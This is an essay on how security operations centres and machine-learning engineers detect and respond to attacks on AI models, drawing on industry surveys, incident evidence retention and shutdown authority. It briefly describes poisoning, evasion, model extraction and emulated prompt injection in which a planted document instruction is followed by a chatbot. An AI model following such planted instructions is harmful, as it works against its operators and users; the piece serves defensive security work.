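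Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried most about phishing and malware. Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attacks on models because large companies had published them. One organisation that rented its models expected the provider to handle such attacks. The sample had no startups and many banks, hospitals and security companies, so other businesses were probably no better prepared.

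In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why engineers did so little about these attacks. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, without mentioning security in the advertisement, and interviewed them for 80 minutes on average. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

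Their employers and courses had rarely required them to learn about the subject. Several also misjudged the risk. One worked for a company that offered its models through an API, but thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to feed them altered inputs. Another, at a bank, trusted the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models, although clients could query those models directly. Even engineers who understood the danger had deadlines, and some would not accept a defence that made a model less accurate. (Freelancers may have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff do, so the sample could exaggerate how isolated engineers are.)

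It is hard to tell how much has changed since then, because the newer studies cover different questions. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. They found that those with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. But they recruited some of the 12 at a conference in 2023, so the answers are older than the paper. Of the six statistical tests they report, only the result for a privacy background would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

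*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) covers SOC staff in 17 organisations, but it is about using language models in a SOC, not defending the models from attack. According to earlier interviews it cites, SOCs had adopted few machine-learning tools because the alarms were unreliable and staff could not test the models well enough. Some analysts may therefore know machine learning mainly as a source of bad alarms.

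### Are most incidents ordinary intrusions?

A sceptic could reply that these differences matter little, because the existing SOC can deal with attackers who steal keys and hijack servers, so a company needs no special team for AI.

The best survey evidence on this comes from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They collected 139 anonymous questionnaires, mostly by messaging people in online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Of the 139, 24 (17%) said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers asked these people to describe what had happened:

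| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Stolen computing power, a botnet or intercepted traffic | 4 |
| Too little to identify the attack | 9 |

Ten of the 15 identifiable cases look like ordinary security problems, which supports the sceptic. The support is stronger if two of the evasion replies are excluded, because they concerned recognition errors in self-driving vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. When asked for their most pressing security challenge, the practitioners also named conventional threats, such as poor access control, more often than attacks on machine learning (35 times versus 21).

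However, because of the nine vague replies, attacks on machine learning could make up anywhere from 5 (21%) to 14 (58%) of the 24 cases. Respondents could also report only the attacks they had noticed, and fewer than a third said they knew much about machine-learning security. If engineers like those in the Upwork interviews don't monitor for model extraction, they won't report any. The survey predates the spread of agents, so it is a poor guide to how common prompt injection is now.

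One of the poisoning cases would have been hard for any SOC to detect. Employees at a partner company who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They had permission to change the labels, so no rule for detecting intruders would have fired.

*You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes a more careful version of the sceptic's argument. It emphasises changes to the wider system and managers' decisions about which risks are acceptable, instead of trying to make the model resist every attack. For instance, a company could block an agent from sending files outside the company, whatever the model outputs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that applications built on language models have enough new weak points to need their own incident detection, with audit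 logs that follow the application's workflow. It is a position paper, so it supports this with reasoning and a design rather than a count of incidents.

The surveys give most companies little reason to set up a separate AI security team, and even less to exclude engineers from the existing one. An engineer on call to the SOC at night may be more useful than a new department. Even when intruders hijacked Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency, an analyst needed someone who could tell which jobs were legitimate.

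### What analysts mean by a false alarm

An engineer who sends alerts to a SOC is adding to a long queue. Yang, Iyer, Wang and colleagues studied one SOC's network alerts from 2018 to 2022. There were 115 million alerts, or about 79,000 a day, and 11 known successful attacks in that period. That is roughly 10 million alerts for each successful attack, although some alerts may have been about failed attempts. Twenty extra alerts a day about a chatbot would hardly change the total, but each could take a long time to check because the analyst doesn't know what is normal for that chatbot.

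For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. The 99% figure is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey participants' own figures varied widely. One reported a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. Still, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false positives.

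In interviews, analysts used "false positive" for two things: a false alarm, where no security event has occurred, and a benign trigger, where the rule matches exactly what its author intended but the activity has a legitimate purpose. One SOC had a customer who seemed to sell folding tables. Every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for SQL injection, because the same words form a command that deletes a database table. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off, since a real attacker might use the command.

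Interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. This may help explain why an earlier study found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a serious problem, although academics generally did. Better detectors would reduce false alarms, but only information about planned work would help an analyst recognise a benign trigger. One SOC wasted time on a flood of unusual network messages from a newly installed security tool because nobody had told the analysts about it, even though the networking team sat next to them. A new model, a load test or an internal exercise in attacking the chatbot could easily cause the same problem.

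Analysts may also find it hard to explain an alert to an engineer. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts were often right about which alarms were real threats but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. A correct hunch may be enough to escalate an alert inside the SOC, but it probably won't persuade a product team to take its model offline.

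### What engineers monitor

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 less formal sources, such as preprints, company blogs and tool documentation. They recorded why each author thought monitoring was necessary. Declining model performance was the most common reason, at 28% in the less formal sources and 13% in the academic ones. Attacks on security and privacy came up in 5% or less.

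The stated goals were similar. Performance and quality made up about 47% of them, privacy made up 1.3%, and no category was specifically about detecting attacks. By a rough count of the reviewers' lists of what each work monitors, about 70 works track data drift and about 15 track robustness or privacy, the two aspects closest to attacks. The second count overstates the attention to attacks, because robustness also covers harmless noise in the input.

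Only one of the 136 works aimed to prevent alert fatigue. An engineering team that forwards its drift alarms to a SOC may therefore be sending alerts that nobody designed for busy analysts.

The review leaves out work on large language models, and its search ended in early 2025, so engineers who run chatbots may pay more attention to attacks than these figures suggest. The figures also reflect what people write about, which may differ from what companies monitor.

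### Who owns an alert about a model's behaviour

Suppose a chatbot starts refusing half as many harmful requests as it did last week. An engineer sees the change on a dashboard and suspects the latest release. The security operations center (SOC) doesn't see the dashboard. If it did, it might notice that most of the newly answered requests came from 30 accounts opened on the same day.

Most of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed had no rule for such cases. One said that nobody was responsible for security. Others assigned the job to a security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company. The interviewee from the bank had never worked on a project with the security team and said they lived in "two different sets of worlds".

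Engineering teams were isolated from one another too. Some data scientists didn't know how their company collected its data, and one data engineer knew little about the models that would use that data. This is a particular problem with poisoning, because the attack enters through the data team's work and its effects appear in a product another team runs.

A more recent poll, conducted in 2026 by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, governance and security workers, suggests that responsibility is still unclear. According to Compare the Cloud (2026), 20% of the 681 European respondents could not identify who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm. Only 42% were confident that they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to managers or regulators.

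*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that organisations decide in advance who approves new tools, who reviews model updates and who is responsible for dealing with a decline in safety. For the chatbot, the company could have an engineer check whether the release explains the change while an analyst checks the accounts. One of them should keep the alert open until both checks are finished, or each may assume the other has closed it.

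### Words that mean different things

Even when the two teams talk, they can misunderstand each other because they use the same terms differently. To an engineer who runs a spam filter, a false positive is a genuine email that the filter has blocked, while to an analyst it is an alert that needs no response. If an attacker poisoned the filter so that it blocked a competitor's emails, the engineer could report a rise in false positives, and the analyst might close the ticket, thinking that no response was needed.

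The word "model" causes similar trouble. An engineer may mean the file of weights, while an analyst means the whole chatbot. If the analyst asks whether the model has changed, the engineer may say no even though somebody has edited the chatbot's instructions, document store or tools. Security staff also use the term "threat model" for a description of who might attack a system and how. The engineer who thought attackers needed access to the company's servers to alter inputs had the wrong threat model.

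Some of the Upwork interviewees confused adversarial machine learning, the usual academic name for attacks on models, with generative adversarial networks, a training method in which two networks compete. Another interviewee used "data threats" to mean ordinary drift.

The two professions may also count different events as incidents. A respondent in a study by Grosse and colleagues described "something kind of like a poisoning attack". A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. A SOC would probably not call this an incident, but it disrupted the engineers' release. Grosse and colleagues found that their respondents often did not distinguish attacks from accidental failures, so a company that asks its staff to "report AI incidents" is likely to receive reports of both.

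### How long to keep prompts

Engineers and investigators need to keep prompts for different lengths of time. One Upwork interviewee compared current data with data from a month earlier to look for changes. For this comparison, a company can calculate summary figures, such as average prompt length and the share of each language, then delete the text. Investigators need the exact words, and they may not know they need them until much later.

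The second campaign against Ray clusters may have run for about 14 months before researchers noticed it. If an attack on a chatbot went unnoticed for that long and the company kept prompts for 30 days, the log would cover only the last 7% of the attack. Keeping all prompts for two years would cover the whole attack but create the large store of private text that companies try to avoid. Respondents to the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues named privacy 16 times among their main challenges, sometimes citing European data-protection law.

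*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct security events without keeping unnecessary sensitive content, but it doesn't say how many days to keep it. One compromise is to keep accounts, times, token counts and tool names for a year or more, keep session text for 30 days, and preserve the text of any session that raises an alert. This works if something looks suspicious within the month, but it would lose the first prompts of an attack that nobody suspected until the second month.

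### What to keep when a model changes

When a model starts giving bad answers, an engineer will naturally want to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. This may be the quickest way to protect users, but it can destroy evidence, much as wiping a hacked laptop does. It may also fail to remove the problem, since retraining on data that contains planted examples can produce another poisoned model.

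In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked what investigators should collect after an attack. The possibilities they raised included the model file, queries, training data, architecture, telemetry and hardware, but they had no settled answer. Applications built on language models add retrieved documents, stored memories, tool calls and third-party services to the list.

Old versions of a model are fairly cheap to store. A company that replaced a 140 GB model every month would need about 1.7 TB to keep a year of them. It should also save the instructions, tool list and settings used with each version, because the weights alone may not reproduce the model's behaviour. Keeping every version of the training data could cost much more, but a list of files with their hashes would at least show which files had changed.

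A company that rents its model from a provider can't save the weights, but it can record the exact version it used and save that version's answers to a fixed set of test prompts. Once the provider withdraws the model, investigators can't test it with new prompts.

Investigators should also keep the inputs that the attacker used. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attack on one model often works on another, and that engineers have no clear way to confirm that a repaired model has lost the weakness and still performs as well as before. Engineers can first rerun the attack on the repaired model using the saved inputs, although a model that passes this check may still be vulnerable to a slightly different attack.

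### Who may switch a model off

ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports on a poll of more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and related jobs. It found that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting an AI system down.

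These figures measure what the respondents know, which may be less than what their companies can do. An auditor might not know how to stop a chatbot that an engineer could stop in a minute. Excluding the 56%, about 73% of respondents said an hour or less. But they didn't have to prove it, and an employee who doesn't know the procedure won't be much help if an incident happens overnight.

Companies need the technical ability to halt an AI process, but ISACA stresses in a comment on the results that they also have to decide who can halt it and under what conditions. Many SOCs lack the authority to halt activity even on ordinary networks. An analyst at an outsourced SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could monitor and notify customers but could not shut down their communications. SOCs are also wary of automatic responses because of false positives. Before the 2013 break-in at the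 American retailer Target, security staff had disabled a function that could have deleted the attackers' malware automatically.

Stopping a model can itself do serious damage, because other systems may depend on its answers and its owner may lose sales. Microsoft was able to suspend its chatbot Tay after users taught it to write offensive messages, but a company may be unable to recall a model that already runs on thousands of customers' devices.

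A company can make the decision easier by agreeing on smaller steps first. It might allow any analyst to revoke an agent's credentials or block its uploads, let the engineer on call restore an earlier version, and require the product's owner to approve a full shutdown. An analyst who is unsure about an alert is more likely to block uploads for an hour than to take down a service that thousands of people use.

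### Playbooks and rehearsed attacks

Several organisations have tried to bring the two professions' work together. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has reviewed the gaps defenders face and published a framework for responding to AI incidents. In January 2025 the US government issued a playbook on how AI companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about threats and incidents. MITRE has worked on attack emulation for chatbots, in which a team carries out known attacks under controlled conditions and checks which logs and alerts the attacks produce.

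These efforts address different gaps. A response framework can specify who does what after an alert, while a sharing playbook helps when two companies each have part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. Emulating an attack is the most direct test of detection. A team can plant an instruction in a document and, if the chatbot follows it, check whether the SOC receives an alert. If no alert arrives, the engineers can see which missing field or log would have helped.

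In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, which ATLAS now provides, and for detection rules that analysts could share, which several vendors now publish. They also wanted ways to work out how far an attack had spread and to isolate the affected model. Progress on those seems slower.

There is little sign that anyone has measured whether the playbooks work. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, describes responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It lists "operationally validated" playbooks among the things the field still needs to produce, along with more exercises and better tools for investigating poisoned training data.

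A basic test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the same simulated attack to 20 teams, half of them with a playbook, and record how long each team took to recognise the attack, find the model's owner and stop the damage. Some teams should not know that an exercise is coming, and some attacks should start on a Saturday.
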